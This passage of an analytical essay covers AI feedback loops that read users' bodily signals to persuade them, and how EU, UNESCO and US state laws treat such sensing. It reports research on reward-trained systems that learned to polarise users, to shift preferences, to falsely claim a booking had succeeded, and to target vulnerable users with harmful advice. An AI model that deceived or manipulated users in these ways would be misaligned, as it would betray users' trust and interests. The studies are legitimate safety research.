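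Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, came closer to steering people toward a chosen brain state. Ten volunteers each memorised a target picture and then looked at a series of others. The system used their EEG to generate new pictures, aiming for responses like those to the target, and over ten steps the volunteers rated the pictures as increasingly similar to it. The team excluded four of the ten from its correlation analyses because of poor recordings, and the study materials give no numerical threshold for exclusion. Li and colleagues also point out that quite different pictures can produce similar EEG, so matching the signal doesn't guarantee the same experience. In a separate task, they tried to make people feel happier, and average ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. That task used the volunteers' own ratings as feedback, not their EEG.

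The coffeehouse example needs much less than this. The agent needs only a rough sign of interest to choose between the engine and the sound system, and gaze can provide that. Rosenberg has the man's pupils contract at a provocative remark, but arousal normally widens pupils, so an agent that followed his rule would drop the remarks that interested the man most. Even a correct reading of interest doesn't show agreement, since a listener's pulse can quicken because an argument is persuasive or because it is irritating.

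### Moving the decision, and who would want to

The evidence that an agent's words can influence people is much stronger, and most of it comes from systems with no body sensors. *AI out-persuades expert human persuaders in text-based dialogue* (2026) pooled 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people and found that frontier AI models shifted political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did.

People's choices can change as well as their attitudes. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 2,012 people each picked a book to receive. One book in five was sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20 per cent of the time. The last column shows what share of the books participants named as promoted really were promoted, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

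| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

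Persuasion nearly tripled the rate, while position on the page had little effect. The stakes were low, since roughly two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen.

Rosenberg's scenario depends on concealment. Instructing the chatbot to hide its aim reduced its success by a third, though it still did far better than the search engine. Velez and colleagues ran an eight-week covert campaign that barely shifted opinions, and they conclude that an AI company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect. Open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers.

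A text-only version of Rosenberg's controller already exists. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts, at each turn, how far a reply will shift the listener's belief. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift belief the most. On a 100-point scale, this made open-source chatbots 2.32 points more persuasive and commercial ones 0.63 points more persuasive. A body-sensing agent would need to outperform this text-only method, and Wei and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

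Sellers have an obvious reason to set such a goal. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 45 per cent of American consumers already use generative AI to research products, and report that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in chatbots. Commercial interest in sensing is at an earlier stage. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) describes a Meta device that would record speech and analyse tone, pace, pauses and breathing. Companies patent many things they never build, so the patent is evidence of little more than interest. Rosenberg worries that tactics for better upselling would also work for propaganda. He doesn't regard the upselling itself as a threat to society.

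### Influence that nobody asked for

A loop can also steer people even without a sponsor. Suppose a company trains a system to raise a measured response, such as clicks, thumbs-up ratings or an engagement reading. The system can do this by giving people what they want, or by changing people so that they want what it can easily supply.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study the second possibility in systems that choose what to show people on news and social media sites. They trace a causal path from a recommendation to the user's opinions, from those opinions to later clicks, and from the clicks to the system's reward. If changing opinions increases the reward, a capable system can learn that it does, even though nobody programmed it to. Under their proposed test, a system exploits user tampering if it would have learned to recommend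 something different in a world where its recommendations had no effect on what people liked.

In the simulation, a recommender offered 30 articles in a row from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources and was rewarded for clicks. The simulated users grew more attached to their own side when they saw articles from the other. With a left-wing user, the trained system used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer the user's preferences. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked. In the second half it offered left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click. Centrists, whom the articles couldn't polarise, received centrist articles.

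Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, so it cannot show how strongly real people would react. A crude alternative earned similar rewards by recommending ten articles at random and then sticking with whichever source had done best. This should worry designers, because the training repeatedly produced a harmful strategy when a harmless one would have earned almost as much reward.

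Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, reduce the problem to an example with a few numbers. Bob dislikes conspiracy videos and would score one at −100. Watching one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further video at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his old self. Taking the value of showing nothing as 0, the totals are:

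| Videos shown | Scored by Bob as he is at the time | Scored by Bob as he was at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 |

A system that maximises the middle column, which scores Bob's reactions at the time, has no reason to show him a conspiracy video if it has only one or two turns with him. With three or more, its best strategy is to convince him of the conspiracy and keep showing him such videos. Body sensors make this worse because they can measure only his current reactions, not how he would have reacted to the same video a month ago.

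Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences creates a different problem, because if he arrives as a conspiracy theorist, the system will work to keep him one. Making the system plan only one step ahead removes the incentive to influence him in this example, though Carroll and colleagues find that short planning can create other incentives to influence people. They compare eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences change. Each one either allows influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the system often does best by doing nothing. The numbers in Bob's example could equally describe someone who hates their first exercise class and loves the rest, so they aren't enough to determine which influence is bad.

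Language models can learn similar strategies from user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage violence and drug use in users who rewarded it for agreeing with them. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to recognise them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped somewhat but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

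Other language models simulated the users, and the researchers deliberately wrote signs of gullibility into the descriptions of the vulnerable ones. Vulnerable people would be harder to identify in real life. Body signals might make it easier, but that is speculation.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and harmful behaviour increased in nine out of ten comparisons. One kind of training made a model's social media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5 per cent of the time, but raised the share containing disinformation from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. The same training also made the other model more engaging, but the share of its posts containing disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

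Most of the body-sensing systems tested so far could not learn such long-term strategies. NASA's loops followed fixed rules, and the MIT tutor used engagement scores to choose its next reply, not to retrain its model. The risk would grow if a company used the readings as a training reward over months of use. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the possible outcome "preference laundering": the system gradually shifts what its users want toward what suits the company, and can then be described as serving their wishes.

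### Three tests for manipulation

Whether any of this counts as manipulation depends on the definition, and there is no consensus on one, according to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). Influence might be manipulative because it is hidden, bypasses a person's reasoning, or serves someone else's interests. Rosenberg's coffeehouse example meets all three descriptions, so it can't show which one matters.

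Suppose a tutor, a game and an advertiser all use the same loop. A system that talks to the wearer through an earbud detects from their pulse and gaze when their attention drops, then returns to whatever held their attention before.

| Test | Tutor | Game | Advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it hidden? | Yes, unless the learner knows about the loop | Yes, unless the player knows about the loop | Yes, unless the listener knows about the loop and the sponsor |
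| Does it bypass reasoning? | Mostly no, because the learner can still question the material | Rarely matters until the game asks for money | Depends on whether it finds relevant facts or weak moments |
| Does it serve someone else? | No, unless the company rewards time spent over learning | Partly, if longer play means more sales | Yes |

The test of secrecy treats all three operators alike, and a notice would satisfy it in each case. That seems too harsh on the first adaptive Tetris, which hid its speed changes because pilot players preferred this, and too lenient on an advertiser, since the warning and labels barely reduced the pull of sponsored books. Supporters of the test could demand more than a notice, such as an explanation of the loop's purpose and how it shaped each reply.

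The couple in the coffeehouse fail the test of reasoning because they give the man false testimony, whether or not any sensor is running. The test is harder to apply to the loop. An agent that talks about the engine to someone who cares about engines gives him better reasons to buy, as a good salesperson would. An agent that waits until his signals suggest he is tired, and then asks him to sign, does the opposite. An observer could have trouble telling these apart, because in both cases the agent has responded to a reading. Passing the test isn't enough, either, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made their chatbots more persuasive, including the instruction to supply facts and evidence, also made the chatbots' claims less accurate.

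The test of interests best explains why the tutor seems harmless, but it is too broad on its own. Every shopkeeper serves their own interests, and a customer may still be glad of the purchase. In the e-book experiment, people whom the chatbot had tried to persuade were about as likely to keep their book as people who had used the search engine. Roughly a third of them kept it at first, and that share fell by about five percentage points after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. Applying the test also requires knowing what the company trains its system to do. If a tutoring company starts rewarding its system for engagement instead of learning, the loop begins to serve the company, even though the learner's earbud stays the same.

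A loop is most dangerous when it is secret and serves someone else's interests, because a person who knows about neither the sensing nor the sponsor has no reason to be on guard. The test of reasoning adds less in practice because it is hard to apply. Rosenberg's main remedy also depends on purpose. He proposes banning real-time feedback loops in which AI agents optimise their persuasive impact, which would stop the advertiser but not the tutor.

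### The case for adapting without asking

Designers have good reasons to let a system adapt without consulting its user each time. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) discusses robots that adjust to the people they work with. Asking people to configure a robot takes mental effort and training, and disadvantages those with less time, confidence or technical skill. The operators in the NASA-funded research who had to press a button for help had the same problem. Asking for feedback during use also slows the system down, and people's answers may contradict each other or change over time.

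People constantly adapt to each other without saying so. A teacher slows down when a student looks puzzled, for example, and people don't consider this manipulation. Rosenberg cites research showing that people build rapport by unconsciously matching each other's speech rhythm, gestures and breathing, and accepts that AI tutors and assistants could benefit from doing the same. He objects that with AI the exchange is one-sided. A customer can look for signs of insincerity in a human salesperson's face, but software chooses an avatar's expression for effect. A platform could also remember which tactics had worked on a person while presenting a new character each time, so the customer would never learn whom to distrust.

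Andriella and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned more from a personalised robot tutor in the room than from a personalised voice or on-screen character. They warn that a robot's physical presence may also make people more susceptible to its influence.

Adaptation can be effortless for the user without being secret. Someone can agree to it once, knowing what the system reads and whose goal it serves, and then forget about it, as drivers forget about an automatic gearbox. This preserves most of what designers value, though it wouldn't suit an advertiser whose method depends on the listener not knowing about it.

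The remaining objection is that today's sensors are too poor for a loop to control anyone, which is probably true of precise control. But noisy readings matter less when a system can try many times, as with the cursor that learned from its watchers' brain responses. This would be harder for a sales agent, which would lack the cursor's fixed target and well-timed responses.

A loop with poor sensors can still do harm. An agent that misreads irritation as interest will keep pressing a listener who wants it to stop. Poor sensors also don't prevent a system from learning to influence people through other feedback. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained identified vulnerable users from text alone.

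## What the rules say about reading and influencing users

Rosenberg wants a ban on AI agents that optimise their persuasion in real time, but none of the laws described here contains one. The European Union's AI Act bans some emotion-reading and some harmful manipulation. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has advised its member states to restrict the use of brain data to influence people. American states have mostly extended their privacy laws to cover neural data. The rules that apply to a loop can therefore depend on whether it measures the brain or the pulse, and on whether its estimate of the user's state counts as an emotion.

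### What the EU bans and what people must be told

The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Breaking them can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

One ban in the EU AI Act covers AI systems used "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons (quoted in Covington, 2025). The Act's preamble gives happiness, anger, excitement and satisfaction as examples of emotions, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, which the law firm Stevens & Bolton describes as a broad category. That category includes data about a person's physiology, whether or not the data could identify them.

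The European Commission interprets the bans in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding on courts. Under the guidelines, as reported by the trade publication Biometric Update, software that detects a smile is not recognising an emotion unless it also concludes that the person is happy.

Another ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that the preamble mentions brain interfaces and virtual reality as technologies that could make subliminal techniques easier. The ban doesn't cover brain interfaces in general, but the Commission gives the example of a game that players control through headgear that detects brain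 activity. The game could fall under the ban if AI secretly trained a player's brain to reveal private information, such as bank details.

Emotion recognition is legal outside workplaces and schools, but organisations that use it must tell people when they are exposed to it. The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

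The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, changed some of these dates. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the regulation postponed the high-risk duties for biometrics, education and employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the postponement doesn't extend to the other transparency duties, so the duty to tell people about emotion recognition has applied since August 2026.

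### Is attention an emotion?

Suppose a European school gave its pupils the MIT tutor, which adapts its replies to an engagement score from an EEG headband. Brain waves are physiological data, so the tutor's legality would depend on whether engagement counts as an emotion.

The preamble's examples do not include engagement or attention, but the list is open-ended. The Commission's guidelines nearly settle the question, because one of their examples of a banned practice is a school using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. The guidelines do allow a school to use software that tracks where students look during an online exam, because it infers no emotion.

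A supplier could still argue that its product isn't an emotion recognition system because it estimates mental effort, which isn't a feeling. The attention example doesn't rule this out, since it starts from a system that already counts as emotion recognition. The tutor's instructions to the language model weaken the argument by stating that learners with high scores enjoy complex material. That infers a feeling from a ratio of brain waves, much like inferring happiness from a smile. Deleting that statement would help the supplier's case, although the headband and the formula would stay the same.

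The supplier could also present a low score as tiredness, which the Act treats as a physical state. The engagement index can't show whether this is right, because alpha and theta power rise both when people are bored and when they are sleepy, two states that the Act treats differently.

If the tutor's inferences count as emotion recognition, the school can't use it. If they don't, the school would mainly have to follow data-protection law and make sure pupils know they are dealing with an AI, unless the system also assessed their work, which would make it high-risk. The Commission considers a language app that recognises emotions legal when someone uses it privately but banned when a school requires it. By that reasoning, a student could choose to wear the headband for homework, but a teacher couldn't assign it.

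The ban is so broad that it treats a helpful tutor the same as a dashboard for spying on bored pupils. The preamble justifies it on the grounds that emotion recognition is unreliable and that people at school or work are in a weak position to refuse. The evidence on the engagement index supports the first reason, and the second would hold even if the sensors were perfect.

### Secret sensing under the manipulation ban

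Wei and colleagues tested a headset chatbot that received its listener's heart rate and pupil data and argued without mentioning them. The ban on emotion inference wouldn't apply to such a product sold for home use, because that ban covers only work and education. The manipulation ban could apply, but only if the product met every condition in the table.

| Condition | Does the chatbot meet it? |
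|---|---|
| It uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguable. The listener hears every word but doesn't know why the chatbot chose it |
| It appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful. Opinions moved about half a point further on a seven-point scale, and nobody tested the ability to decide |
| The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Unknown. The experiment measured opinions and not decisions |
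| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Unlikely for an opinion about social media, more plausible for a bad loan or a refused medical treatment |

The ban also covers systems that have such an effect without the company intending it. But the condition about harm would allow most commercial persuasion, including that of the salespeople in Rosenberg's coffeehouse, even though their false testimony is plainly deceptive. Buying a car he didn't need would be a financial loss for the man, but a regulator would have to show that the loss was significant.

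The high threshold can reasonably be defended, because much ordinary advertising tries to influence people without their noticing, and the Commission's guidelines deliberately leave room for lawful persuasion. Without a test of harm, regulators would have to decide which advertisements were too subtle. But the threshold also makes it hard to apply the ban to many small pushes, each harmless to the person who receives it.

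A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The list doesn't include short-lived states such as tiredness, which an agent could exploit by waiting to ask for a signature until its listener's signals suggest they are tired.

The duty to inform is a better fit. It applies to emotion recognition systems, whose purpose is to identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. The researchers prompted their chatbot to infer the listener's state and choose a tone accordingly. That probably meets the definition, which depends on the system's purpose, even though they didn't claim the chatbot recognised emotions successfully. A company running it would have to tell users about the sensing.

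This provision wouldn't require it to tell them which position the chatbot was arguing for or who was paying. The experiments on disclosure suggest that telling listeners the position would protect them more than telling them only about the sensing.

A system that escapes the AI Act's bans may still be unlawful under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The GDPR requires a company to tell people what personal data it collects and why, so fully secret sensing would be illegal whether or not a pulse reveals an emotion. But a listener who read in a privacy notice that the headset uses heart data "to personalise conversations" would learn little about the persuasion.

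### UNESCO's advice to governments

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology on 11 November 2025. In a brochure, UNESCO's British, Canadian and German commissions describe it as the first global standard in the field and put UNESCO's membership at 194 states. Some of its provisions go well beyond the AI Act's.

According to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, under the provisions on influence, governments should prohibit using neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes, restrict its use for nudging, prohibit using neurotechnology for marketing during sleep, and set specific rules for neuromarketing, which uses brain measurements to study or sell to consumers. These provisions are directly relevant to closed-loop systems, because a system that chooses its next message based on the last brain reading is a recommender that can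 nudge. None of them, as summarised, includes the AI Act's condition of significant harm.

According to Smedley (2025), writing for the UK's UNESCO commission, the Recommendation advises against non-therapeutic use of neurotechnology for children and young people, because their brains are still developing. It warns against monitoring employees' productivity or profiling them, and stresses explicit consent and transparency. It also calls for stricter regulation of products that influence behaviour or foster addiction.

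A government that followed this advice would keep the EEG tutor away from schoolchildren without having to decide whether attention is an emotion. Its position on the headset chatbot would be less certain, because the provisions on nudging and recommender systems concern neural data, and each country's legal definition would determine whether that includes pulse or pupil readings.

Each country also chooses whether to pass any law. Global Issues' *Mind over machine* (2025) reports that the Recommendation advises governments to set up legal and ethical frameworks but does not require them to. UNESCO offers tools to help governments assess their readiness and the ethical impact of particular projects. A company that ignores the Recommendation breaks no law unless its own government has passed one.

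### What counts as neural data in American states

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, which can include misuse of neural data, but it judges them case by case, according to Antonopoulos's *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law, covers neural data from medical settings but not from most consumer devices, according to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026).

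States have partly filled the gap. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four state laws on neural data. Three added neural data to the sensitive categories in an existing consumer privacy law, while Montana amended its genetic information law. Their definitions rely on the difference between the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) and the peripheral nervous system (the nerves that connect it to the rest of the body).

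| State, and when the law took effect | What it covers | EEG headband | Heart rate and pupil size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Measurements of either system, if used or intended to identify someone | Only if used for identification | Only if used for identification, and if they count as neural or other bodily data |
| California, January 2025 | Measurements of either system, unless inferred from non-neural information | Yes, with extra protection when a business uses the data to infer characteristics | Heart rate probably not, pupil size unclear |
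| Montana, October 2025 | Data from neurotechnology or from measuring either system, but not physical effects of neural activity | Yes, but perhaps only for companies that handle genetic data | Pupil size no, heart rate probably not |
| Connecticut, July 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system | Yes | No |

Lawyers disagree about whether heart rate counts as data from the nervous system. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) treats heart rate from a wearable as data from the circulatory system, which puts it outside California's definition of neural data. Victory describes heart rate, breathing and pupil size as signals from the peripheral nervous system. Both descriptions are fair, since nerves control how fast the heart beats. Arnold & Porter's reading might even put fNIRS in doubt, which estimates brain activity from blood oxygen, though a court would probably accept that fNIRS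 is meant to measure the brain.

Colorado's law covers brain data only when it is used to identify people, which companies don't generally do, so the law could apply to almost nothing. Montana's law may not cover a headband maker that never touches DNA, because legislators amended a law written for genetic-testing companies and, perhaps by accident, kept its definition of who must comply. Connecticut's law covers a narrow range of data but is strict about who must comply. According to *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (Spivack and Victory, 2025), controlling sensitive data is enough to bring a business under the law, even if it has few customers.

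Two more states acted in 2026. Delaware's governor signed a bill on 2 September that classifies neural data as sensitive from 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. Companies will need consent to process it, and will have to show that the processing is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed.

From 2028, Vermont's new consumer privacy law will require consent for neural data. A separate act, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026), took effect in May and recognises a right to protection from "unauthorized access to or manipulation of an individual's brain activity". This is the closest any of the six states comes to addressing influence directly.

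But the act doesn't define neurotechnology and gives businesses no duties, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* notes. It also doesn't define manipulation, and even a conversation changes the listener's brain activity. An earlier version would have let individuals sue, according to Cooley (2026). Vermont's advisory council on AI has until 15 January 2027 to propose definitions.

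### Consent to collection, silence on influence

The state laws protect the EEG tutor's users better than the chatbot's. In Connecticut, a company selling the tutor directly to adults would need consent to process their EEG. Connecticut's neural-data rules would not cover the chatbot's heart and pupil readings, and California's and Montana's probably wouldn't either. Colorado's would cover them only if the company used them to identify people.

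Other protections might apply to the chatbot. Connecticut and Vermont give extra protection to health data, but Vermont defines it as data that a company uses to identify someone's physical or mental health condition. A company could use a racing pulse to choose its next argument without identifying any such condition. The FTC could treat the hidden sensing as deceptive. This may be the strongest American remedy, but it would depend on the agency choosing to bring a case.

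Even where a neural-data law applies in full, it governs how a company obtains and handles the readings. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for these laws, told Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025) that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana aim to protect the data, not to regulate any algorithm that uses it. Someone who agreed to "personalised lessons" could find that the tutor now aims to keep them subscribed. Requiring companies to stay within a disclosed purpose offers some protection, but a vague purpose would cover both teaching users and keeping them subscribed.

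Cooley surveyed nine bills in six states in early 2026, most of which would leave enforcement to state attorneys general. Some covered how neural data is used as well as how it is collected. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* describes proposals on employers who collect workers' neural data to monitor or evaluate them.

### The MIND Act

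The *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (MIND Act) is the federal bill that comes closest to addressing influence on users. It would give the FTC a year to study neural data and recommend a regulatory framework, but it would not ban anything in the private sector. Senators Schumer, Cantwell and Markey introduced the bill in September 2025, and Congress has not enacted it.

It covers more than the state laws do. Besides neural data, it includes "other related data", meaning bodily or behavioural information that can reveal a mental state. Its examples include heart-rate variability, eye-tracking patterns, voice analysis and facial expressions. The headset chatbot's readings would easily qualify. The FTC would also have to consider which practices the law should forbid, such as those designed to manipulate behaviour, and which uses it should prohibit even when people consent.

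The bill itself would impose binding rules only on federal agencies. After the FTC's report, the White House would have 180 days to write guidance and another 60 to make it binding. The ban on non-compliant equipment would begin a year later, about two years and eight months after the bill became law if each office used all its time.

### Armed forces, laboratories and plain text

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army also sold a headset to the public, the Act would cover only its civilian use. American state privacy laws protect people as consumers, so they largely don't cover soldiers at work.

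Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, reports on a $1.2 million project in which the US Air Force and the company Neurable are studying whether headphones with EEG sensors can track cognitive fitness. Neurable's consumer headphones already detect when attention drops and prompt the wearer to take a "Brain Break". The Air Force version would compare brain signals with performance under pressures such as sleep loss, then alert service members to changes so that they learn to adjust. The idea goes back to NASA's training experiment, in which six students learned to steady their own engagement.

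In the article, which the Marine Corps Times also carried, James Giordano of the National Defense University, speaking for himself, argues that such uses need continuing consent and a chance to opt out without penalty. Pauzauskie worries that superiors could discriminate against people whose brains don't reach the desired state. Neurable replies that its feedback is informational, like a heart-rate monitor's, and the Air Force laboratory says that it fully informs its research participants and anonymises their EEG. Those assurances suit an experiment, but they would mean less if commanders began to expect everyone to wear the headset, because it is harder to refuse a superior than a researcher.

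The MIND Act could close part of this gap because its definition of a federal agency appears to include the Defense Department. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes international discussion of governance as still emerging. Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026) summarises a November report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, which found no brain-computer interface on sale that reliably takes healthy people beyond normal human ability. Nexithon suggests that defence buyers assess each intended use, not just the device, before their first purchase.

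The AI Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, which would generally cover experiments like Wei's, though ethics boards and the GDPR still apply. Its emotion ban covers only inferences from biometric data, so it would stop the EEG tutor but not a school chatbot that detects boredom from the wording of a pupil's messages. This is odd, since most of the evidence for AI persuasion comes from text, though pupils have far more control over what they type than over their brain waves.

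### Too narrow, or not needed?

Victory questions whether neural data is the right thing to regulate. A broad definition covers almost everything the body does, including typing, because nerves move the fingers. But a narrow one misses data that reveals just as much, since a company that combines heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech may learn more about someone's emotions than it would from an EEG. Laws about neural data can also encourage an exaggerated belief that devices read minds. Victory wants lawmakers to specify which uses or outcomes worry them.

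Researchers disagree about whether new rights are needed. In a debate reported in Digital Watch's *Neurotechnology and privacy*, Damian Eke of the University of Nottingham argued that existing European rules recognise neural data only implicitly and don't deal with it adequately. The legal researcher Petra Zandonella countered that the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights is already broad enough, and that a new right to mental privacy could create legal uncertainty.

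Zandonella's argument is stronger in Europe, where the GDPR covers both pulse and brain-wave data, than in the United States, which has no general data protection law. In that context, the Neurorights Foundation briefing *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026) calls the state laws critical steps for people who buy neurotechnology. *When Thought Becomes Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that clear rules would help the industry by winning consumers' trust.

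Cathy Kipp, the Colorado senator who sponsored the first of these laws, offers a better reason for singling out recordings. She asks what companies will be able to read in five years from data they collect today. An EEG file that now yields a crude engagement score might later reveal a disease. This concern justifies strict rules on storing and selling raw recordings, but it has little bearing on influence, which happens during the conversation and needs no stored file. The same concern applies to years of heart data.

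In September 2026, the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, shifted the debate toward how these systems influence users. Its statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, warns that they could shape cognition "through continuous feedback loops" and that a narrow focus on data governance isn't enough. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), the group wants regulators to look beyond individual devices to the infrastructure that connects them, such as data pipelines, AI models, cloud services and business practices. The group also concedes that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed, and asks for rules proportionate to both current and plausible future capabilities.

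Regulating how companies use body signals would avoid the dispute over whether a pulse counts as neural data. But a regulator would then need to see the operator's prompt and training reward, which American neural-data laws don't require companies to disclose.
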